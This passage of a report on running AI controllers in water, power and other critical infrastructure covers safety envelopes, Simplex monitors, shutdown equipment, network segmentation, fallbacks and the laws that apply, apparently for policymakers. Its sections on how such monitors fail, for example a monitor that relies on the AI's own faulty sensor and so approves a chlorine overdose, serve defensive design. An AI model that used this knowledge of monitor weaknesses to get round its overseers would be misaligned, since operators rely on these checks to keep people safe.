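| Safety envelope | Commands beyond fixed limits | Slow errors within the limits | Use in aircraft; for AI, mostly analysis and simulation |
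| Separate shutdown equipment | A process has already become dangerous | Loss of service; faulty sensors; disabled shutdowns | Long industrial use, with known failures |
| Network segmentation and one-way links | Intruders or commands cross from one network to another | Bad advice that people carry across | Long industrial use; little public evidence with AI |
| Staged rollout with rollback | A bad update reaches every site at once | Faults that appear only after the trial | Experience with ordinary software |
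| Islanding and local control | A cascade arrives from outside | Flaws already inside; no help from neighbours | Use on power grids, with mixed results |
| Manual fallback | The automatic system stops or becomes untrustworthy | Lower capacity; too few staff | Real attacks on electricity and water |

### Limited permissions

An AI agent uses a computer account to read data or change settings, and its operator decides what that account can do. If the account can only read pump data, the agent can't mistakenly stop a pump through it, and neither can an intruder who takes over the agent.

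An agent that has to act can submit a request, such as raising one pump to 60 per cent, to a gatekeeper program that checks it against rules. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test for language models that advise industrial plants, uses a similar separation. The model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator decides whether the action is eligible and records the first check it fails. The evaluator is designed for testing models and is not certified to protect a plant.

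Permissions also need to cover combinations of actions. If an agent may close any one of a town's forty valves for maintenance, it can cut off the whole town by closing them one after another. A limit of two closed valves at a time prevents this, but designers have to foresee the problem to set that limit.

### How the Simplex architecture works

A safety envelope puts fixed limits on what an AI system may command, and a separate, simpler device enforces them. One well-known way to build it is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains its three parts: an advanced controller that engineers can't fully verify, a simple backup controller that they can, and a monitor that chooses between them. With an AI system as the advanced controller, it works as follows:

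1. The AI reads its sensors and proposes a command.
2. Before the command reaches the equipment, the monitor predicts the state it would lead to.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the plant within its limits from that state, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and gives control to the backup.
5. The AI regains control only when staff, or a rule they set earlier, allow it.

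The check in step 3 is stricter than a check that the plant is within its limits now. Suppose that a pump fills a tank by 1 per cent a minute and takes two minutes to stop. At 99 per cent the tank is still within its limits, but the backup can't stop it from overflowing. Only levels up to 98 per cent are "recoverable". If the monitor checks once a minute, it has to switch to the backup once the level passes 97 per cent, because the level can rise by another 1 per cent before the next check.

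The backup can be crude. Auto GCAS, an American system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots. This is good field evidence for the principle, although the "advanced controller" in this case is usually a human pilot.

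The evidence for AI is weaker. *GURU* (2026) cites research on flight control and spacecraft and proposes a version for AI agents in engineering. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because complete verification of realistic learning systems is not yet feasible. The monitor restricts what the AI can do when the conditions for safe operation no longer hold, but it doesn't make the AI's decisions correct.

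Safety then depends on the monitor and the backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the monitor and the AI run on the same operating system, a crash of that system disables both. Separate hardware avoids this, but if forty plants buy the same monitor, a flaw in it can also cause a common-mode failure.

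### An AI that asks for too much chlorine

*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes AI controllers for a simulated water network with five places to add chlorine and 17 to measure it. The controllers balance five goals: low infection risk, few breaches of the chlorine limits, low chlorine use, even levels across the network, and smooth dosing. A controller developed this way might occasionally breach the limits if that sufficiently improved its performance on the other goals, so a separate device should also enforce them.

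In a hypothetical plant, the normal dose is 1 milligram of chlorine per litre (mg/L), and the envelope allows 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L. The example assumes that none of the chlorine reacts, so the level in the water equals the dose. During maintenance the plant runs on a fixed dose, and the chlorine sensor drifts until it shows only a sixth of the true level. When staff switch the AI back on, the sensor reads 0.17 mg/L, and the AI requests a dose of 6 mg/L to raise the reading to 1.0.

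The monitor calculates doses from pump speed and water flow, so it doesn't need the chlorine sensor. Water at this plant goes straight to customers, and no controller can take the chlorine back out, so a dose of 6 mg/L would lead to an unrecoverable state. The monitor blocks the request, and the backup adds a fixed 1.0 mg/L. Cutting the request to 2.0 mg/L instead would be worse, because the plant would add twice the normal dose until someone fixed the sensor.

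A slow error is harder to catch. Suppose instead the sensor loses 1 per cent of its sensitivity each day while the AI is running. The AI raises the dose slightly every day to keep the reading at 1.0 mg/L. Each request is within the envelope until the true level reaches 2.0 mg/L, after about 69 days. If the sensor gained sensitivity at the same rate, the AI would halve the chlorine level in about the same time, leaving the water less protected against microbes.

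The monitor fails altogether if it checks the chlorine level measured by the AI's own sensor. In the slow case, it gets a reading of 1.0 mg/L every day, however high the true level goes. In the sudden case, it predicts that a dose of 6 mg/L will bring the reading to 1.0, so it approves the overdose.

An independent sensor exposes both errors. If an alarm sounds when the AI's sensor reads 20 per cent below the independent one, the slow drift triggers it after about 22 days, when the true level is 1.25 mg/L. The alarm doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but the backup can run on its fixed dose while someone tests a sample by hand.

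| What the monitor relies on | Sudden request for 6 mg/L | Sensor losing 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limits, from pump speed and flow | Blocks it | Acts at 2.0 mg/L, after about 69 days |
| The AI's own chlorine sensor | Approves it | Never acts |
| Dose limits and an independent chlorine sensor | Blocks it and reveals the faulty reading | Warns at 1.25 mg/L, after about 22 days |

The second sensor should also work differently from the first, because two identical sensors in the same water may collect dirt at the same rate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the general point that different sensing methods reduce shared failures.

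Real plants have had both kinds of error without AI. A sensor maker's white paper on Water Online describes a chlorine sensor fouled by iron deposits. The control system added chlorine to correct a shortfall that didn't exist, and over 65 days a second sensor, not used for control, showed the real chlorine level rising by roughly 10 per cent in each operating cycle. The company sells the second sensor, so it has an interest in the comparison.

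*Glassford Service Reservoir Chlorine overdose*, a report by Scotland's drinking-water regulator (DWQR), describes a more serious case. In October 2018, a fault between the sensor and the dosing control turned a correct reading of 0.7 mg/L into 0. The control raised dosing to its maximum, and an operator who visited the site didn't notice. Too much chlorine went into the supply for about 18 hours, and the level may have reached 3.5 mg/L. The system limited dosing to 90 per cent of the pumps' capacity, but the pumps were too large for the site, so the limit still allowed a serious overdose.

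### Equipment that can only stop the process

Industrial plants have used separate safety shutdown equipment for decades. It has its own sensor and its own way to stop the process, such as a valve or a pump switch. It doesn't run the plant, so it is simpler to test than an AI controller.

A water plant can stop safely while its tanks hold enough water. On a power grid, a shutdown that protects one generator can endanger the rest, as the Iberian blackout showed. For a grid, a backup that keeps the service running is better, if engineers can build one.

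An incident at a Scottish water treatment works in September 2021 shows the value of a separate sensor and how staff can undermine a shutdown system. According to DWQR's *Herricks WTW Loss of Disinfection*, an air lock stopped chlorine from reaching the water at 2:45 a.m., although the pump was still running. Staff had disabled one automatic shutdown to avoid alarms from an unreliable second pump, and another alarm never reached the control centre. A sensor further along the process detected the low chlorine and shut the works down at 4:42 a.m. Undisinfected water had already entered a storage tank, though later samples passed microbiological tests.

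The shutdown also fails if its sensor misses the danger. WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation* describes a faulty valve that let about eight gallons of undiluted potassium hydroxide into a pipe. A probe should have detected the change in acidity, sounded an alarm and stopped the pumps, but it missed the chemical.

Attackers can target shutdown equipment, as they did at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. If an AI system can change the shutdown limits, or shares a network with the equipment that enforces them, one intrusion could compromise both the system and the equipment.

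### Keeping networks apart

Segmentation divides a computer network into parts with few, closely controlled connections between them. A one-way link is more restrictive. For example, an optical fibre from an industrial plant can have only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so data can leave the plant but no commands can come back.

CISA and its partner agencies favour having the plant send data out to the AI instead of giving the AI standing access to the plant's network. An intruder who took over the AI could then read or falsify its output but couldn't use the link to open a valve.

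The drawback is that such an AI can only advise. Software updates also need another way in, often a technician's laptop, which can carry malware. And a person can still act on bad advice. In the grid scenario by Thapa and colleagues, the operator gives the unsafe switching order himself, so a one-way link wouldn't have stopped it.

If an AI has to control equipment directly, it can run on hardware inside the plant, behind a gatekeeper that passes only a short list of commands. Running on local hardware also keeps it working when the internet connection fails.

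The 2026 attacks on American water utilities showed the danger of leaving controllers open to the internet. They are weaker evidence of how much network segmentation helps, because public accounts don't compare the victims with similar utilities whose networks were well segmented.

### Updating a few sites first

Staged rollout limits how many sites a bad update can reach before anyone notices. Suppose a company runs 1,000 pumping stations, and an update has a flaw with a 10 per cent chance each day of causing a visible fault at any one station. If the company updates ten stations first, it has a 65 per cent chance of discovering the flaw within a day and a 96 per cent chance within three, while the other 990 stations are still running the old version.

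These figures assume that the flaw appears at random. If it appears only in frost, a July trial at ten stations will miss it. The first group should therefore include stations with different equipment and conditions. A three-day trial would also miss the slow chlorine error, which took 22 days to set off an alarm even with an independent sensor.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, requires a working copy of that version. If the AI runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may have withdrawn that copy. Rollback also doesn't undo damage already done. The computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed stayed down after the company withdrew the update.

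That failure also shows a conflict between safety and security. CrowdStrike sent out detection rules quickly because customers without them may be exposed to a new attack. An AI supplier with an urgent security fix faces the same conflict, since a three-day trial leaves 990 stations unprotected in the meantime. A trial of a few hours would still have caught CrowdStrike's error, which crashed computers almost at once.

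### Islands and local control

Islanding disconnects part of a network to protect that part from failures elsewhere. A power island has to balance its own supply and demand immediately. If a town uses 80 MW and its local power stations can produce only 50 MW, it has to disconnect customers using 30 MW or its grid will collapse too. The island also needs a controller on site, because one that depends on a distant cloud service may stop working when the island separates.

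A water company can close valves to confine contaminated water to one district. A border post can keep a local copy of the watch list and continue checking travellers when the central database fails, although it will miss anyone added since the copy was last updated.

Parts of a system that run as islands can't draw on neighbouring parts for support. Islanding has had mixed results on power grids, including failed local restarts after the Iberian blackout. Local control therefore needs testing under realistic conditions, with the central system actually disconnected.

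### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

The best-documented case of manual fallback followed a cyberattack on three Ukrainian electricity companies on 23 December 2015. According to ICS-CERT, then the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, the attackers used legitimate login details to open breakers remotely, cutting power to more than 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* records that the US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

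The attackers also damaged software that the companies needed for a remote restart. But the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of EnergyWire's reporting. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. They restored all service within three to six hours, while the central control system was still infected.

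This is strong evidence for fallback, because it worked against attackers who had deliberately disabled normal recovery. However, SANS warned that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. Running a grid without a control centre also carries risks, and the Ukrainian companies were still operating under constraints after power was restored. Recovering from a simultaneous failure across a whole country would require far more field staff than the three companies needed.

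Even at a single site, a manual fallback can fail because the operator is too far away. One evening in August 2024, chlorine dosing stopped at a Scottish water treatment works. The first standby operator had reached the legal limit on working hours, and the second was two hours away. DWQR's *Alligin WTW Loss of disinfection* reports that the plant kept running without chlorine during the journey. A plant like this needs an automatic shutdown that keeps it off until someone arrives.

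### When an off switch is usable

Sienicki and Sienicki write that switching off a misbehaving AI system works well for a model on known hardware, but that it depends on people noticing the danger in time, being able to reach all the relevant parts and not causing something worse by stopping them. Switching off one copy doesn't stop other copies or undo orders that people and machines have already carried out.

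Depending on an AI makes its off switch harder to use, even when the switch works perfectly. Suppose staff think there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI is putting dangerous doses of chlorine into a region's water. If switching it off would leave the region with no water, they will probably leave it running while they investigate. But they can switch it off at the first suspicion if the plants can return to simple automatic controllers at slightly higher cost.

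For this reason, the fallback shouldn't always be manual. If each of the forty plants keeps its old controller, the region can disconnect the AI without finding 80 people to turn valves. But the old controllers need maintenance and mustn't depend on the AI's data or its faulty sensors. Some sites will still need people, because the attack or fault that makes the AI untrustworthy may also have damaged ordinary automation.

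An unused fallback can fail without anyone noticing. In May 2024, a Scottish treatment works switched to its second chlorine pump, but staff had left that pump in "pause" mode after maintenance, so it added no chlorine. DWQR called the incident entirely avoidable. If a fallback develops a hidden fault once every two years on average, and each test finds the fault and staff repair it immediately, a fallback tested once a year will be out of order about 21 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 2 per cent.

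Regularly running each plant without the AI provides such a test and keeps staff familiar with the work. If each of forty plants does this one day in thirty, only one or two will be off the AI on a typical day. If the AI normally cuts energy bills by 10 per cent, losing it one day in thirty costs only about a third of 1 per cent of the original bill. To test whether the whole region can cope, operators could gradually increase the number of plants running without the AI at the same time, during periods of low demand, and stop if they find a shortage of staff or equipment.

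### Central, federated or local control

The same designs work differently depending on who gives the orders. Central control has one system command every site, while local control lets each site decide alone. Federated control is a middle option in which sites share forecasts and agree on joint plans, but each site's controller or staff can refuse an order that would breach local limits.

Centralising can reduce the power reserves a country needs. Suppose that ten regions each have a forecast that is typically wrong by 100 MW, and that their errors are independent. If every region keeps twice its typical error in reserve, the country needs 2,000 MW. A central controller that pools the errors needs only about 630 MW for the same margin, provided that the lines can carry power wherever it is needed. In a federated arrangement, each region might keep 100 MW and agree to lend it, for a total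 of 1,000 MW. This requires more reserve than central control, but a region that loses contact still has some of its own.

If all ten regions rely on one AI forecast, their errors may no longer cancel out, and the country could need the full 2,000 MW.

| | Central | Federated | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Highest in normal operation, because one plan covers all sites | Most of the gain, but agreement takes time | Lowest, because each site keeps its own reserves |
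| Spread of failure | A wrong order can reach every site | Sites can refuse a wrong order, but may share a flawed model | Often stays at one site, unless sites use the same equipment |
| Security burden | One valuable target, with specialist defenders | Every site and the shared connections need protection | Many smaller targets, often with few specialists |
| Cost | Cheapest to run, until operators add an independent fallback | Site controllers and coordination | Duplicate staff and equipment |

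Local safety limits don't guarantee that the whole system is safe. If each of ten regions may import an extra 100 MW, they can all stay within their limits and still add 1,000 MW to a line that can't carry it. A federated system therefore also needs limits on totals. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a review of AI in communications networks, describes versions of Simplex in which every local controller has its own check. It calls safety in such systems a substantially harder problem, because engineers have to analyse how the controllers interact as well as what each one does.

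Federated control looks like the best starting point for water, because towns have little need to coordinate pumps minute by minute. Electricity needs more central planning, with fast protection at the substation. Agencies could share watch-list entries and corrections while each makes its own decisions about travellers. These judgements come from analysis, because nobody appears to have run one of these services with AI under all three arrangements and compared the results.

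German regional grid companies have some field experience with a local veto, through their checks on switching commands. Such checks take time, so companies have to agree beforehand which emergency commands can skip them. An intruder in the central system would try those commands first.

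## What do laws and official guidance require?

Few laws require operators to give an AI system limited permissions, an independent safety envelope and a tested fallback. The most detailed official advice is voluntary, and the European Union has postponed its main duties for AI in infrastructure until December 2027. Regulators' powers over shared suppliers are strongest in finance and weaker in electricity, water and food.

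### The December 2025 principles

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). They come from seven countries: Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance has four principles:

- Understand AI. Operators should learn its particular risks, train their staff, and agree with suppliers who is responsible for what.
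- Consider whether OT needs it. An established technology may do the job with less complexity.
- Set up governance and testing. New systems should run on test equipment before they go near a working plant.
- Build in oversight and fail-safes. Operators should keep an inventory of AI components, log what they do and plan for their failure.

The agencies say that people remain responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. They advise operators to limit an AI system's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Operators should also decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Emergency plans should cover the new ways the plant can fail and how to bypass or replace the AI.

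Their firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because these models can invent plausible but false information. A read-only assistant such as GridCompanion could still help staff investigate a fault, as long as it doesn't decide what is safe.

Under the guidance, operators should also demand that suppliers disclose which products contain AI, where the model runs and whether it works without the supplier's cloud. Operators should be able to switch AI features off, and suppliers should tell them if they discover that the AI can give improper advice. A small water company has little power to insist on such terms, but forty companies negotiating together might succeed.

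The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and that following it is voluntary. A court or regulator might still use it as evidence of what a careful operator would do.

### The EU AI Act and infrastructure

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements, apart from bans, on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but this part of the high-risk list does not cover food supply.

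The term "safety component" is narrower than it sounds. The Act's introduction gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example, and excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity. In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition. According to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or automation do not qualify.

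This matters for programs that schedule pumps to save electricity. Suppliers sell these programs to cut costs, but the programs can let a water tower run low. The 2024 definition would fit them better because it also covered any component whose failure endangers people or property. The new explanation emphasises the supplier's intention.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system's output and stop the system. Their ability to catch its mistakes also depends on time, practice and independent information, which a supplier can't guarantee.

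Article 26 sets duties for the organisations that use the systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists five: following the supplier's instructions, providing competent oversight, ensuring the quality of input data, monitoring the system and keeping logs, and suspending it if risks emerge. They read most of these as duties to take care, but the duty to suspend as absolute. On that reading, if risks emerged, a utility that can't run without its AI system would have to either break the law or cut off its customers.

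These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley (2026). Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those on the infrastructure, border and police lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the Act's transitional rules, most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A controller that a private utility installs in early 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the duties.

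### Borders, police and national security

The high-risk list also covers many police and border systems, such as those that assess whether a traveller is a security risk, but it excludes the verification of travel documents. The high-risk duties therefore generally apply to software that searches a watch list for a traveller's face, but not to an e-gate that compares her with her own passport photo.

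Some bans have applied since February 2025. Police may not use AI that relies only on a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, including countering a specific terrorist threat, and they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority.

For systems that identify people at a distance, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule may therefore not apply where a false match would do the most harm. The EU's large border databases are in any case exempt from the Act until 2030.

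The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. It covers a screening program that police use to investigate ordinary crime, but not the same program when an intelligence service uses it only for national security. Programmes like SKYNET would be outside the Act even if a European state ran them, and only human rights law and national oversight of intelligence services would restrain them.

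| Use of AI | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Monitoring water pressure to keep people safe | High-risk |
| Scheduling pumps solely to save electricity | Probably not high-risk |
| Forecasting what food shops will sell | Not on the high-risk list |
| Comparing a traveller with her own passport photo | Generally not high-risk |
| Searching a watch list for a traveller's face | High-risk |
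| Predicting crime solely from a person's profile | Banned |
| Work exclusively for national security | Outside the Act |

### How finance counts its shared suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in dealing with firms' dependence on the same providers. The reason, according to Nikhil Rathi, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, is that one failure can affect the whole financial system when those providers serve thousands of firms (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*).

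The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets regulators measure this dependence:

1. Each bank, insurer or other financial firm keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and reports it to its supervisor.
2. European supervisors combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms rely on for important work, and how hard each would be to replace.
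3. They designate the most important suppliers as critical.
4. A lead supervisor can then demand information from those suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes.

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) published their first list of critical ICT third-party service providers on 18 November 2025, according to Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*. It has 19 companies, and National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg among them.

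Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". HM Treasury announced the first four, the cloud providers Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle, in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Their designations took effect on 13 July 2026. Regulators can now collect information from them, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that five more followed on 17 November, bringing the total to nine.

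Britain has designated cloud providers, some of which also sell AI, but no company that mainly develops AI models. The Treasury's July announcement doesn't mention AI. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating both AI and cloud providers, and according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), the committee said the government might later need to add specific AI firms. The government expects the total number of designated providers to remain small.

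The oversight is also limited to the resilience of services that the suppliers provide to British financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). If a water company ran its pumps through one of these suppliers' clouds, financial regulators would have no power to check whether the pumps could run without it.

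### Energy, water and food

Energy, water and food appear to have no equivalent of DORA's combined registers. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires larger organisations in all three sectors to manage the risks from their direct suppliers. It also covers cloud providers directly, but not AI developers as such. NIS2 allows EU bodies to jointly assess critical supply chains but doesn't require them to. A companion directive on critical organisations requires governments to assess how sectors depend on one another.

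Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate critical suppliers to operators in sectors such as energy and water, but not food.

After the 2003 blackout, Congress authorised mandatory standards for the US high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, federal energy regulators approve them, and fines for violations can exceed $1 million a day. The security standards cover matters such as access to control systems, recovery plans and the risks of buying software. They have no special rules for AI and apply to it much as they do to other software.

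Two thresholds limit what these standards require. The standards cover equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, so they could exclude a model that schedules power stations a day ahead, even though a bad schedule can leave the grid short of reserves. The rules also depend on the size of each site, and are generally less strict for a control centre that runs less than 1,500 MW of generation. If forty companies each ran 500 MW with the same AI controller, each would be below the threshold, but together they would run 20,000 MW, about ten times the generation whose loss began the Iberian collapse.

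Federal rules for water are weaker. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, and to prepare emergency plans. About four in five community water systems are too small for the law to apply.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing, but it also requires operators of critical infrastructure facilities controlled wholly or partly by AI to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. This duty begins only after the AI system is in use. A written policy also guarantees little by itself. Shelby argues that a financial firm's fallback plan is worthless unless the firm has the staff to carry it out and practises it.

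A September 2026 order from New York's Public Service Commission requires electricity, gas and water utilities to include a complete inventory of their AI systems in their first reports. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission cited a "growing dependency" on AI as a risk, along with faults such as misconfiguration and false output. The order opened an inquiry, though the headline calls it an audit. No utility had yet filed an inventory under the order, so the growing dependency was a reason for the inquiry rather than a finding. The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with common AI governance frameworks. If the inventories name suppliers, it could also count how many of the state's utilities rely on each one.

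### A dependence that nobody has to measure

Most of these rules apply to a single operator, product or site. The table compares them with the main ways shared AI systems can fail.

| Failure | Closest existing duty or advice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's AI system stops | Voluntary advice on fallbacks; EU duties from December 2027 | Systems that don't count as high-risk |
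| Many operators share a flawed model | DORA's registers, for finance | Counting the users in energy, water and food |
| A bad update reaches every site | US grid rules on testing changes | Making sure operators don't all update at once |
| A failure spreads between sectors | Risk assessments by EU governments | Detailed knowledge of which AI models the sectors share |
| An AI system gives wrong results unnoticed | EU monitoring and logging duties | Errors that no single operator can see |
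| A government misuses surveillance | EU bans and police rules | National security |

In the example where 40 water plants share an AI model and 12 people can run them by hand, every plant could pass its own inspection by naming the same 12 people, without any operator breaking a rule.

The EU's register of high-risk systems wouldn't show how many plants share a model, because suppliers must register infrastructure systems with national authorities but utilities don't have to register that they use them. The EU can consider how many business users a general-purpose model has when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, but that figure doesn't show how many of those users run pumps or power stations.

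Incident reports would also miss some shared failures. Under the AI Act, suppliers must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Most blackouts end within a day or two, so a supplier could argue that one was not irreversible and did not have to be reported unless it caused deaths or serious damage.

Shelby attributes part of the gap to a difference between two kinds of rule. AI laws cover whether a system is fit to rely on, while resilience rules cover whether the service can continue without it. A firm can have an accurate, fair and well-documented AI system and still be unable to work when its supplier fails. The N-1 criterion is a strong resilience rule for electricity. A similar rule for AI would require a region's services to survive the loss of any one model or supplier, and someone would first have to find out which services use which models and suppliers.

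Operators have little reason to volunteer for that work. Reed and colleagues argue that close monitoring can produce evidence against the firm that does it, so firms have a reason to prefer ignorance. Microsoft funded their research and is on both the EU and the British lists of critical suppliers, but the argument applies equally to a utility that discovers a flaw it shares with its neighbours. A regulator is better placed to look, because it can see all the companies and doesn't run any of them.

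### The case against more duties

More rules could also make services less safe. If every change to an AI model needed official approval, suppliers would be slower to fix weaknesses that attackers were already using. Attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems in July 2026, so a defence delayed by a three-month review may come too late. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by leaving systems used solely for cybersecurity out of its infrastructure list.

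Small utilities would find new paperwork hardest. The EU accepted a similar argument in 2026 when it weakened the Act's duty on staff training, partly because of the cost to smaller companies. The original Act required every organisation to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough, but the amended version only requires measures to support their learning. The change lowers costs, but the duty is one of the few aimed at the people who have to catch the system's mistakes.

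Fixed compliance costs can increase centralisation. If certifying a product costs €500,000, a supplier serving 1,000 utilities can recover this by charging each €500, while one serving ten has to charge each €50,000. Utilities would move to the larger supplier and come to depend on the same product.

These objections apply more strongly to requiring approval before use than to requiring an inventory. If all 50,000 American community water systems spent 20 hours each on an inventory, it would take a million hours. If 200 suppliers spent 100 hours each reporting which utilities they serve, it would take 20,000. Suppliers already know their customers, though they may not know which AI model is inside a component they bought from someone else. An attacker could use the combined list to choose which supplier to target first, so the regulator would have to guard it as carefully as the utilities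 guard their controls.
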